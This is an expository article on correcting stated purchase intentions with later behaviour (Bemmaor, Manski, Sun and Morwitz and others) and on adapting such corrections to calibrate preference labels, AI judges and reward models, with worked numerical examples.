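*Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (Infosino, 1986) compared consumers' ratings of how likely they were to buy one new product with their later purchases. The ratings came from a mail survey conducted a few weeks before the product's launch. How the company promoted and distributed the product significantly affected sales. A conversion rate from a heavily promoted launch would therefore be too high for a launch with little promotion.

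As Sun and Morwitz explain, Infosino treated a rating as a sign of how much the person would be willing to pay. A company can use this to forecast sales at a price it has not tried. Suppose the most that people with a certain rating would pay is normally distributed, with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $20. Half of them would buy at $50, but only 31% would buy at $60. The model does not account for people changing their intentions after the survey.

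Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, dropped Morrison's assumption that everyone is equally likely to change their mind. People who intend to buy may change their minds more or less often than people who do not intend to, and this difference determines whether a survey overstates or understates sales.

A simplified version, in which everyone is certain either to buy or not to buy at the time of the survey, shows why. Let m be the share of people who intend to buy. Let c₁ be the share of them who reconsider, and c₀ the share of everyone else who reconsiders. People who reconsider end up buying with probability m. The share that buys is then:

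m × [1 + (1 − m) × (c₀ − c₁)]

The table applies this formula to a population in which 20% intend to buy.

| Intenders who reconsider | Others who reconsider | Share that buys |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 26.4% |

The second row could describe an exciting new gadget, which many people plan to buy and then forget about. The third could describe cars, which people often have to replace unexpectedly. Morrison's model needs a separate bias term to produce either result.

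The formula also gives limits on the share of people who buy. The share is lowest, at 4%, if every intender reconsiders and nobody else does, and highest, at 36%, if only the others reconsider. Bemmaor derived limits of this kind for the full model and found that actual purchase rates fell within them, except in predictable cases such as new products and business markets. A modified version of the model deals with new products.

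### What intentions can reveal at best

All these models are meant to explain why people don't do what they say they will. Manski (1990), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, asked how much a researcher could learn from intentions if people forecast their own behaviour perfectly rationally. Even then, intentions only narrow the range in which the probability of buying can lie.

Suppose that people answer "yes" to "Do you intend to buy a car?" whenever their chance of buying one is above 50%. Those who say "yes" could then have an average chance of anything from 50% to 100%, and those who say "no" could have anything from 0% to 50%. If 10% of people say "yes", the limits on the purchase rate are:

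- Lowest: 10% × 0.5 + 90% × 0 = 5%
- Highest: 10% × 1 + 90% × 0.5 = 55%

The range is 50 points wide whatever share of people say "yes", and surveying more people does not narrow it.

This affects how researchers should read a gap between intentions and purchases. If 10% of people intend to buy and 5% do, it looks as though half of them exaggerated. But the same figures could come from rational people who each had a 50% chance and said so as well as a yes-or-no question allowed. Two samples from Sun and Morwitz fall just inside the lower limit:

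| Product | Said they would buy within a year | Limits on the purchase rate | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9.5% | 4.8% to 54.8% | 5.1% |
| Computers | 22.6% | 11.3% to 61.3% | 12.3% |

In other data, Manski found mixed evidence on whether behaviour stays within the limits. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* also considers two other kinds of question. One asks people for a probability, as Juster's scale does, which removes the problem because someone with a 50% chance can say so. The other offers more categories. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* extends the limits to questions with several ordered answers, using households' predictions about their income.

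### Correcting each household separately

The models so far give the same purchase probability to everyone with the same answer. But a wealthy household with an old car may be more likely to follow through on a plan to replace it than a poor household with a new one. Hsiao and colleagues found that a weighted average of stated intentions predicted purchases well when they combined it with other information about the respondent.

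Sun and Morwitz built a fuller model of this kind. It uses characteristics such as income, occupation and family size, and has a step for each of their three reasons why intentions and purchases differ:

1. **Overreporting.** Each household has a true intention, but it may also produce an answer that has nothing to do with that intention. The model assumes that the household reports whichever of the two is higher.
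2. **Changed circumstances.** The model adjusts the household's interest in buying for changes after the survey.
3. **Imperfect follow-through.** The model allows influences that the researcher cannot observe to differ between the intention and the purchase.

For a yes-or-no question, the first step gives a simple formula:

share that says "yes" = true intenders + (1 − true intenders) × π

Here π is the chance that a household without a true intention says "yes" anyway. Sun and Morwitz estimated it at 4.78% on average for cars. In the sample they used to fit the model, 9.9% of households said they would buy a car within a year. The formula implies that about 5.3% truly intended to, which is close to the 5.0% who bought one. But the researchers used those purchases to estimate the model, so the match doesn't prove that the other households who said "yes" exaggerated.

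Overreporting was higher for computers, which were new and fashionable at the time. A household with no true intention of buying one within the year had a 13.25% chance of saying it would buy one in 7 to 12 months.

Households with more education appeared to exaggerate less, but this finding depends on Sun and Morwitz's assumption that education affects exaggeration and not real interest in buying a computer. Their model needs at least one such characteristic to separate the two. If education also affected interest in ways that income and occupation do not capture, the model would wrongly attribute that effect to exaggeration.

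The second step made little practical difference. The researchers had no information on changed circumstances for the car buyers. For computers, the only changes that mattered were buying a car after the survey and moving into a rented or owned home. Both reduced the chance of buying a computer, but the larger effect was less than one percentage point for a household with a 12% chance. The data did not include prices or promotions, which might have mattered more.

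In the third step, the correlation between the unobserved influences on intentions and on purchases was about 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for computers. People had more experience buying cars, so their intentions may have been better informed.

Sun and Morwitz removed the steps one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows a measure of fit called BIC, which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

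| Version of the model | Cars | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 1,727.0 | 2,207.4 |
| No overreporting | 1,781.9 | 2,297.1 |
| No changed circumstances | No data | 2,241.6 |
| No correlation between unobserved influences | 1,758.2 | 2,222.2 |

Overreporting mattered most for both products. For computers, however, the version without changed circumstances has a better log-likelihood, the measure of fit before any penalty, than the full model (−2,043.0 against −2,081.8). Adding a step to a model should never make this measure worse, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

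### How accurate the forecasts were

Sun and Morwitz fitted the model to 2,000 households surveyed about cars in late 1988 and 3,315 surveyed about computers in January 1986. They then used it to forecast purchases by 1,000 and 1,105 households surveyed a year later. For each household, the forecast combined the two probabilities in the usual way:

P(buys, given the answer) = P(gives the answer and buys) / P(gives the answer)

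In the later samples, the gap between intentions and purchases depended on how far ahead people planned to buy. For computers, 7.4% of households intended to buy within six months and 6.4% did, but 15.3% intended to buy in 7 to 12 months and only 5.7% did. Some of the second group had bought sooner than they planned.

The table compares three forecasts with the number of households that bought within a year. The last column gives the forecast from the fullest version of the model, which also allows for groups of households that respond differently.

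| Stated intention | Households | Bought | Morrison | Bemmaor | Sun and Morwitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car within 12 months | 95 | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
| No car | 905 | 9 | 114 | 43 | 10 |
| **All car forecasts** | **1,000** | **51** | **152** | **95** | **53** |
| Computer within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 50 | 52 | 61 |
| Computer in 7–12 months | 168 | 64 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| No computer | 855 | 13 | 29 | 45 | 14 |
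| **All computer forecasts** | **1,105** | **136** | **138** | **159** | **140** |

Sun and Morwitz's forecasts were within two households of the true figure in every group. Morrison's model came closest to the total for computers, but only because two errors offset each other: it predicted too few purchases by households that said they intended to buy and too many by the rest.

These results are less impressive than they look, because neither market had changed much. About 5.0% of households in the first car survey bought a car, and about 12.2% in the first computer survey bought a computer. A company that assumed the same rates a year later would have forecast 50 cars and 135 computers, closer to the true totals than the forecasts from Sun and Morwitz's model. Their comparison also left out the simplest correction, applying the previous year's conversion rate for each answer.

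The test of Morrison's model may also have been unfair. Its bias term should bring the average forecast into line with earlier purchases, yet the model predicted that 15% of households would buy a car when only 5% had bought one the year before.

The model should be most useful for telling apart households that gave the same answer. Sun and Morwitz report that 92% of their predictions were correct for households that intended to buy a car, compared with 74% for Bemmaor's model. They report 94% for the 905 households that did not intend to buy one, but predicting that none of these would buy a car would have been right 99% of the time. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the model predicted 10 buyers and 9 households bought, at most 19 predictions could be wrong, which is 2% of the 905 rather than the 6% that Sun and Morwitz's figure implies. The evidence that the model identifies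 individual buyers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it predicts totals.

The purchase data also have a weakness, because Sun and Morwitz relied on what people reported in a later survey. In Hini's *Developing a Method of Collecting Purchase Probability Data in Telephone Interviews* (1997), members of a video store predicted how many videos they would hire in the next four weeks. Hini compared their predictions with the store's computer records and with what they later remembered. Using memory made the predictions look significantly more accurate than they were. The effect was similar for each type of question Hini tested, so it may not change which method comes out best. A developer can avoid the problem by logging what users do.

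### Which corrections have held up

Armstrong and colleagues tested the simpler methods more broadly. The table shows each method's error relative to a forecast of no change in sales. The last column uses a forecasting formula they developed from Bemmaor's model.

| Data | A rate for each answer | Two rates | Average intention minus bias | Bemmaor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cars, 1978–87 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
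| US cars, 1961–65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| US wireless, 2 months | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| US wireless, 3 months | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| US wireless, 6 months | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| US wireless, 12 months | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Bemmaor's model had or tied for the lowest error in every row, and did at least as well as the average of all four methods. Armstrong and colleagues had not expected this. But the model's lead over the next best method was often tiny, and the result for US cars in 1987–89 comes from only three forecasts.

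In Sun and Morwitz's data, the same model forecast almost twice as many car purchases as people made. The two studies may have estimated the model differently. Armstrong and colleagues used the previous period's purchases to estimate how often people changed their minds, which kept the forecasts close to recent experience.

Using two rates worked better than using a separate rate for each answer in the French data, which had ten categories of intention. Separate rates worked better for wireless services, even though each survey covered only 100 people and offered five answers. No general rule determines how finely to divide the answers, so a company should test both methods on past data.

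The simple corrections have therefore worked well for established products with recent purchase records. Bemmaor's model is a good choice when a company needs only total sales. Sun and Morwitz's model is more promising when the company needs to know who will buy, but its test was much narrower, covering two products and one later year for each. Fixed weights from other companies have the weakest support.

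### Using a correction on a new product

Armstrong and colleagues make no claims about new products, because their methods need past sales data for the same product. For new products, Sun and Morwitz suggest that a company either run a pilot study that records both intentions and purchases or use the correction from a closely related product.

The data allow a rough test of borrowing one product's purchase rates to correct intention scores for another. Among households that intended to buy a car, 44% did so within the year, compared with 1% of the rest. For computers, the rates were 49% and 1.5%. The table shows the results of applying each product's rates to the other.

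| Product | Bought | Forecast if every intender buys and nobody else does | Forecast with the other product's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 51 | 95 | 61 |
| Computers | 136 | 250 | 119 |

The borrowed rates were off by 19% for cars and 13% for computers, while assuming that people would do what they said overstated purchases of both by more than 80%, so an imperfect correction can be much better than none. But cars and computers were expensive goods that households planned to buy, and Kalwani and Silk's results suggest that the same rates would work less well for a brand of soap.

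Sun and Morwitz tested a version of their model that used no purchase records. They assumed that each characteristic affected intentions and purchases equally, that circumstances did not change, and that the correlation in the third step was 0.53, the average from the meta-analysis of intentions and behaviour. This version's forecasts of 53 car purchases and 141 computer purchases were nearly as accurate as those of the version with records. However, they had also tried correlations of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92, and reported the results for 0.53 because it predicted best. A company launching a new product could not choose the correlation this way, because it would not yet know the sales.

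A correction may also fail for people who never answered the survey, since answering can change what they buy. Heij and Franses (2006), in *Prediction beyond the Survey Sample*, adapted Chandon and colleagues' method to yes-or-no purchases. They questioned some supermarket customers about ready-made food on the way in and others on the way out, so that the questions could not affect the second group's shopping. Like Chandon and colleagues, they predicted each surveyed person's stated intention from other characteristics. They then added the difference between the stated and predicted intentions as a variable in a model of purchases, so that errors in the answers would not distort the estimated effect of intentions.

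The standard version of this method needs everyone's stated intention, so Heij and Franses modified it for the customers questioned on the way out. Their model can estimate what people would have bought if they had not been surveyed. But only 39 of the 360 customers bought the products, so Heij and Franses added seven copies of each buyer's data to illustrate the calculation. The copies contain no new information about shoppers, so the large survey effects in the example are not reliable estimates of real effects.

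## Training a reward model on corrected labels

A purchase correction turns a survey answer into a probability of buying. A developer could similarly turn a preference label into the probability that later behaviour also favours the preferred response, and train the reward model on that probability instead of the original label.

No published study appears to have fitted a purchase intention model to the labels behind a reward model. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, although researchers have tested most of its parts separately:

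1. Link a random sample of labelled pairs to the criterion behaviour. This is the calibration sample.
2. Fit a regression that predicts which response wins in behaviour from the label, its grade and features of the responses, such as length.
3. Use the regression to predict a corrected probability for every labelled pair, including those with no behaviour data.
4. Train the reward model to match these probabilities.

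For the first step, the developer must define what counts as a win. If a user tries both responses and keeps one, the one they keep wins. If each user sees only one response, chosen at random, the developer can compare success rates. Suppose 60% of the users who saw A completed their task and 50% of those who saw B did. The log-odds of success are 0.41 and 0, so A leads by 0.41. That lead is equivalent to A winning 60% of comparisons, because if we randomly pair users of A with users of B and keep the pairs in which only one user succeeded, the user of A succeeded in 60% of them.

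### Training on a probability

Suppose that, in the calibration sample, the preferred response wins in later behaviour 78% of the time when annotators marked it "much better" and 54% of the time when they marked it "slightly better". These numbers are invented. The developer can use them as the probability p in the soft-label loss, where d is again the preferred response's lead:

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

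The derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. Training therefore raises the lead when the predicted probability σ(d) is below p and lowers it when σ(d) is above p, a result that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes in general terms. The loss is smallest at the log-odds of p, which gives these targets:

- "Much better": log(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27
- "Slightly better": log(0.54 / 0.46) = 0.16

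Unlike the ordinary loss, this one rises when the preferred response's score leads by more than the target. For a "much better" pair, the loss is 0.53 when the lead equals the target, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 0.71 when the lead is 3.

A "much better" label now has a target about eight times as large as a "slightly better" one, and the ratio comes from behaviour instead of the developer's guess. But the target still measures only how often a response wins. To also capture preference intensity, or how much each win matters, the developer would need a criterion measured as an amount, such as the time a response saved.

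### Adding length to the regression

Calibrating by grade alone gives every "slightly better" pair the same target, whichever response is longer. If annotators favour length, that bias remains.

To extend the example, suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of pairs at each grade, and longer responses do worse in behaviour than their labels suggest. The regression gives log-odds of the preferred response winning of 1.40 for "much better" and 0.25 for "slightly better", minus 0.40 if that response is longer and plus 0.40 if it is shorter.

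| Grade | Preferred response | Wins in behaviour | Target from grade alone | Target from grade and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | Longer | 73% | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Much better | Shorter | 86% | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Slightly better | Longer | 46% | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Slightly better | Shorter | 66% | 0.16 | 0.65 |

In the third row, the corrected label favours the response that the annotator rejected. A correction based only on the grade could not reverse this label without also reversing the one in the fourth row.

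Calibrating by grade alone shrinks the reward model's preference for length but does not remove it. Among "slightly better" pairs, annotators chose the longer response 60% of the time. The targets from grade alone imply that it wins 51% of the time, but in behaviour it wins only 41%. Among "much better" pairs, those targets imply 56%, but it actually wins about half the time.

Unlike Huang and colleagues' length correction, the regression keeps the advantage of longer answers if they do better on the behavioural criterion. But any fault in that criterion also affects the regression. If the criterion were time spent reading, for example, long answers would score higher whether or not they helped.

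A real regression would use the difference in length between the responses, and could include other features that distort labels, such as formatting or agreement with the user. These features should also be measured as differences between the two responses, so that swapping A and B turns a probability of 70% into 30%. If the right adjustment for length depends on the kind of request, the regression needs a separate length effect for each kind.

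Response times, one measure of intensity, should enter as ranks within each annotator's labels. Kaufmann and colleagues retrained their models on shuffled response times to confirm that the times themselves caused the improvement. Shuffling can also test a calibration. If shuffled grades predict behaviour as well as the real ones, the grades add no information.

### Learning from labels and behaviour together

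The procedure above uses behaviour only to correct the labels. Transport researchers developed an alternative that fits one model to stated and revealed choices together. *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (Ben-Akiva and Morikawa, 1990) applied it to how commuters travel and found that stated intentions had predictive value once the model corrected their biases and errors.

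*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) sets out the method clearly. In its model, stated and actual choices share some preferences, such as the trade-off between time and cost. Stated choices also have their own bias terms and scale parameter, μ, which is below 1 if they are noisier than actual choices.

The Bradley-Terry model is a binary logit, so the method translates directly into a loss for a reward model. The loss is the sum of two parts:

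- For each pair in which A won in behaviour: −log σ(r(A) − r(B))
- For each pair in which annotators preferred A: −log σ(μ · [r(A) − r(B)] + γ · [x(A) − x(B)])

Here x is a feature that may bias the labels, such as length, and γ is the size of that bias. In the earlier breakdown of labelling errors, μ corresponds to the scale factor and γ·x to the feature bias. Training estimates r, μ and γ together. The developer then keeps r and discards μ and γ, as Morikawa and colleagues used only the behavioural part of their model for forecasts.

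An invented example with two kinds of pairs shows how the data can separate the parameters:

| Change to the response | Wins in behaviour | Lead in behaviour | Annotators prefer it | Lead in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact, same length | 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Making it longer | 40% | −0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |

Length cannot affect the first row, so μ must be about 0.80 / 0.41, or 2. Without a length bias, the lead in the second row's labels would then be about −0.8. The actual lead is 0.20, so γ adds about 1.0 for the longer response.

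This works only if the developer knows which features the bias might affect. If annotators also overrate factual corrections, that bias will inflate the model's estimate of the scale. If every feature gets its own bias term, the labels no longer provide any information about r.

Swait and Louviere (1993) used a simpler way to find the scale, which was to rescale the stated data repeatedly until the combined model fitted best. Morikawa and colleagues describe another shortcut, which a developer could adapt to a reward model that already exists:

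1. Train the reward model on the labels as usual.
2. In the calibration sample, regress behaviour on the difference in reward scores and the difference in length.
3. Use the regression's prediction as the corrected lead.

In the example, the regression would multiply the label lead by 0.5 and subtract 0.5 for the longer response. The longer version's lead would change from 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 = −0.4, which matches its behaviour. This uses the data less efficiently but doesn't require retraining the reward model.

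### What the transport studies found

A rail operator wanted to run more high-grade trains, but the existing ones were always full, so past journeys could not show how many new passengers the extra trains would attract. Morikawa and colleagues therefore combined data on 255 real journeys with 434 stated choices, which could show this demand. A developer has the same problem when they want to try a style of response that users have never seen.

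The combined model reproduced the current share of travellers using each form of transport almost exactly. This is weak evidence for the model, because the method forces it to match those shares. The study did not compare the forecast of extra passengers with later passenger numbers.

It also shows how the larger dataset can dominate a combined estimate. Business travellers valued an hour at about 1,500 yen judging by their journeys and about 400 yen judging by their statements, and the combined estimate was about 560 yen. None of the three estimates was precise. A reward model trained on 100,000 labels and 2,000 records of behaviour could be pulled even further towards the labels wherever the two sources disagree. The developer can prevent this by giving each record of behaviour more weight, or by adding a bias term for the feature on which the sources disagree.

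In *Joint mixed logit models of stated and revealed preferences for alternative-fuel vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (2000) used a larger sample of Californian households. They combined 4,656 choices between hypothetical vehicles with 607 purchases made over about 15 months, and tested which preferences the two sources shared. Price, running costs, acceleration, top speed and range had consistent effects across the two sources after rescaling, but vehicle type did not. All else equal, households tended to choose sports cars in the survey and avoid them when buying.

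The purchase data were not always more believable than the survey answers. They appeared to show that people preferred cars that polluted more, because older cars pollute more and the model could not separate pollution from age. Brownstone and colleagues therefore used the purchases to estimate preferences for vehicle types and the survey to estimate preferences about pollution. A developer would also have to decide which preferences to estimate from which data. For example, if users who receive long answers also tend to ask harder questions, the records may make long answers look worse than they are.

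The scale parameter μ is hard to interpret. In the simpler model it was 0.45, which suggests that the survey answers were noisier than the purchases. Allowing households to have different tastes for each fuel raised it to 1.63, which suggests the opposite. A low μ for preference labels may therefore reflect differences in annotators' tastes rather than carelessness.

Brownstone and colleagues had only about 30 variables in their model, so they could examine them one by one. According to Liu and colleagues, the language model LLaMA 7B represents each prompt and response with 4,096 numbers, and training the last layer of a reward model on them amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' numbers. Nobody could check by hand which of these differences have the same effect in labels and behaviour. The developer has to list the likely biases in advance, so the two-step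 procedure is a better starting point. Its regression is small enough to inspect before the expensive training begins.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) may describe the nearest method already in use for language models. It combines preference labels with demonstrations, but demonstrations are examples for the model to imitate, not records of what users did with a response.

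### Corrections for random errors

A developer with no behaviour data could use a label-noise correction instead. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a common assumption, which is that each label flips with some probability, ε. If the true probability of preferring A is p, the share of labels for A will be:

share = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

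p = (share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If A receives 70% of the labels and 10% of labels flip, the corrected probability is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, and A's reward lead rises from 0.85 to 1.10.

This correction always moves probabilities away from 50%, so it makes exaggerated leads larger. It also makes a length bias worse. In the last example, annotators preferred the longer version 55% of the time, but it won only 40% of the time in behaviour. With the same flip rate, the correction raises 55% to 56%.

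The developer also needs to know ε. A repeat test can estimate it, but people may change their answers because they only slightly prefer one response. The Bradley-Terry model already represents a weak preference as a small difference in reward, so treating these changes as noise would correct for them twice. The correction also assumes that the preference behind the labels is stable, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* questions.

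A more flexible correction allows different error rates in each direction. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 85% of the pairs that it wins in behaviour and 35% of those it loses. If they choose it 55% of the time overall, its true win rate is:

(0.55 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 40%

This gets the direction right, but estimating the two error rates requires the same calibration sample as the regression. It also gives one rate for the whole group of pairs, whereas the reward model needs a probability for each pair.

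### Calibrating AI judges

The most similar procedure that has been tested corrects the scores of AI judges. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) wanted to compare AI systems cheaply. They had five systems answer 4,961 prompts and scored every answer with GPT-4.1 nano. They treated GPT-5's scores as correct, but GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much.

The simplest method for correcting the cheap judge's scores with a sample of GPT-5 scores was isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. For preference grades, this would stop "much better" from getting a lower probability than "better" by chance. If "much better" won 69% of the time and "better" won 71%, in equally large samples, both would get 70%. The fuller method first combined the judge's score with the length of the answer.

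| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order | Typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Correction using the score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Correction using the score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Correcting the score alone removed most of the error in the systems' average scores but barely improved their ranking. Adding length to the correction improved the ranking, as the argument about grades and length predicts, although the typical error rose slightly.

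GPT-5 may share some biases with the cheaper judge, so these results do not show that the corrected scores predict what users do. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, Landesberg and Narayan used software tests as the standard, which is much closer to a criterion behaviour. When at least 10% of the answers had test results, calibration reduced the error by 32–84% for the systems it applied to. However, these are errors in a system's average score, and a reward model has to score single responses.

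Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the correction for two error rates on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the two-rate correction at its best setting. The two-rate correction did worse partly because it reduces each judge's score to a yes or no, which discards information.

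The result reversed when the calibration sample was unrepresentative. When one outcome made up 30% or 70% of the calibration sample but about 51% of the test data, the paper's method was off by 0.14 in either direction, while the cruder alternative had almost no bias. A developer who can't draw a representative sample may be better off with the alternative.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) also uses isotonic regression, fitted separately for each judge and dataset because some judges consistently score higher or lower than people do. It calibrates scores to human annotations, so applying the same method to preference labels would replace one stated preference with another.

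### Small calibration samples

Behaviour data are expensive to collect, so the calibration sample may be small. With 100 linked "slightly better" pairs and a win rate of 54%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%. The target lead could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.57, so the developer would not know which response to favour. The developer would need about 1,200 such pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 54% win rate from 50%.

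Small groups within the sample cause a worse problem: if the preferred response won in all ten linked pairs about medicine, the log-odds of it winning would be infinite. Shrinkage, which Morrison's model applies to purchase intentions, avoids this. Suppose all ten pairs are labeled "much better" and the developer gives the overall rate of 78% the same weight as 20 pairs. The estimate becomes (0.78 × 20 + 10) / 30 = 85%, and the target lead is a reasonable 1.76.

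The developer should also account for uncertainty in the calibration itself. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with 1,000 answers, 5% of which had GPT-5 scores. When they treated the calibration as exact, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 21% of the time. Refitting the calibration on 2,000 random resamples and correcting for bias raised that rate to 95%.

For preference labels, a developer could refit the regression on resamples of the linked pairs and count how often each pair's target changes sign. If a target changes sign often, the developer could set it to zero or give the pair less weight in training. This takes little compute because it refits only the regression, not the reward model.

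### Who leaves a record

Users whose behaviour a developer can link to a response may be more engaged than other users, or more likely to have had a problem.

Weighting can undo the imbalance if the developer chose the sample using known probabilities. For example, if the developer linked 20% of paying users and 5% of free users, each linked paying user should count 5 times and each linked free user 20 times. Weighting cannot correct for a group with no linked users.

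Sampling tasks by outcome need not bias comparisons between responses. If a developer includes every failed task but only a quarter of successful ones, the log-odds of success fall by log 4 for every response, and this shift cancels when the developer compares two responses. Morikawa and colleagues had to correct for a similar problem because they recruited rail, bus and car passengers separately, and their forecasts depended on the constant for each form of transport. The shift also fails to cancel if the chance of being included depends on the response as well as the outcome. For example, a confident wrong answer may leave users unaware of a failure, so they never report it.

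Brownstone and colleagues checked for selection by comparing the survey choices of households that later bought a vehicle with those of households that didn't. They found no significant difference in preferences, so they kept both groups. A developer could compare the labels of linked and unlinked users in the same way. Similar labels would be reassuring, but they could not show that the unlinked users would have behaved like the linked ones.

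### When the calibration goes out of date

Training changes the responses that annotators compare. In the invented example, the preferred response was the longer one in 60% of pairs. If a new language model wrote responses of more varied length and this share rose to 90%, responses graded "slightly better" would win 48% of the time. A calibration based on grade alone would still predict 54%. The regression with length would correctly predict 48%, as long as users' reaction to length had not changed.

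Landesberg and Narayan test for such failures by collecting about 50 to 200 new correct scores for each system or period and checking whether the average prediction error is zero. Their calibration passed for three new systems but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. Every system answered the same prompts, so a developer can't assume a calibration still works just because users are asking the same questions.

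For preference labels, 200 new linked pairs would reveal an average error of about 7 percentage points or more. The developer could miss a smaller error, or errors that average out because they are positive for long answers and negative for short ones, and so should also check the main groups of pairs separately. New annotators, a new contractor or new wording for the grades can suddenly change what "much better" means, and each is a reason to collect a new sample before correcting more labels.

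## Checking whether the correction helped

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on preference labels held out from training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the annotator's choice higher. This is the wrong test for a correction because a model does well by agreeing with the labels the developer is trying to correct.

The invented "slightly better" pairs from the calibration example illustrate the problem. In 60% of them, annotators preferred the longer response, but the correction favoured the shorter one.

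| Reward model | Agrees with the labels | Agrees with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces every original label | 100% | 54% |
| Follows every corrected label | 40% | 59% |

A developer who relied on label accuracy would discard the better model.

Held-out labels can also be too noisy to show any improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training barely changed a reward model's accuracy on labels from a single annotator (59.0% before, 58.9% to 60.2% after), but raised it by about 4 percentage points on pairs where all three agreed. Unanimous labels are less noisy, but they keep any bias that annotators share.

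### What accuracy misses

In a separate experiment from the one on swapped choices, Wu tested how much damage can go undetected when reward models are judged by accuracy. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version. Wu tested them all on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

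Wu measured the reward signal as the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one. According to a fitted curve, this lead halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels wrong, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

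Accuracy changes so little because random labeling errors mostly shrink the gaps between responses' scores without changing which response scores higher. Halving those gaps is therefore not always serious, because a developer can offset a uniform reduction by weakening the penalty used in training.

Some of the damage went beyond shrinkage. At 10% corruption, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with no corruption to 0.29 at 30%.

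Label errors did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. A correction mostly reverses labels on close pairs, so its mistakes will mostly be on the pairs where errors do the most harm.

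Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. Selecting with uncorrupted scores improved the grade by 0.335, while selecting with the 50% corrupted model brought no improvement over a random pick. But every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

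The main limitation of this test is its gold standard, which was a reward model trained on the original labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of those labels were already wrong. The test measures how far each model departed from the original labels, and a successful correction would depart from them too.

Choosing the best of several responses is also an easier task for a reward model than training a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark accuracy and the quality of the responses they chose from 16 candidates. It then used 17 reward models to train a language model. Those with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base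 model from the one being trained.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely the scores are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) varied both accuracy and reward variance, which is how much the scores differ between responses to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues note that variance affected training too.

### Calibration on held-out behaviour

The first useful test compares predicted probabilities with behaviour that the developer did not use to fit the correction. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard definition: a model is well calibrated if responses to which it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, the developer sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed win rate in each. The average gap is the expected calibration error:

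error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − observed win rate|

*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real user interactions and shows how to test a correction on data that was not used to fit it. The researchers fitted a simple rescaling of the model's scores on half of a benchmark and measured the error on the other half, where it was below 3%. They had the benchmark's correct answers to compare against, but a developer would have to use users' behaviour instead. Holding out whole users and prompts is also safer, because two pairs from the same person are likely to be similar.

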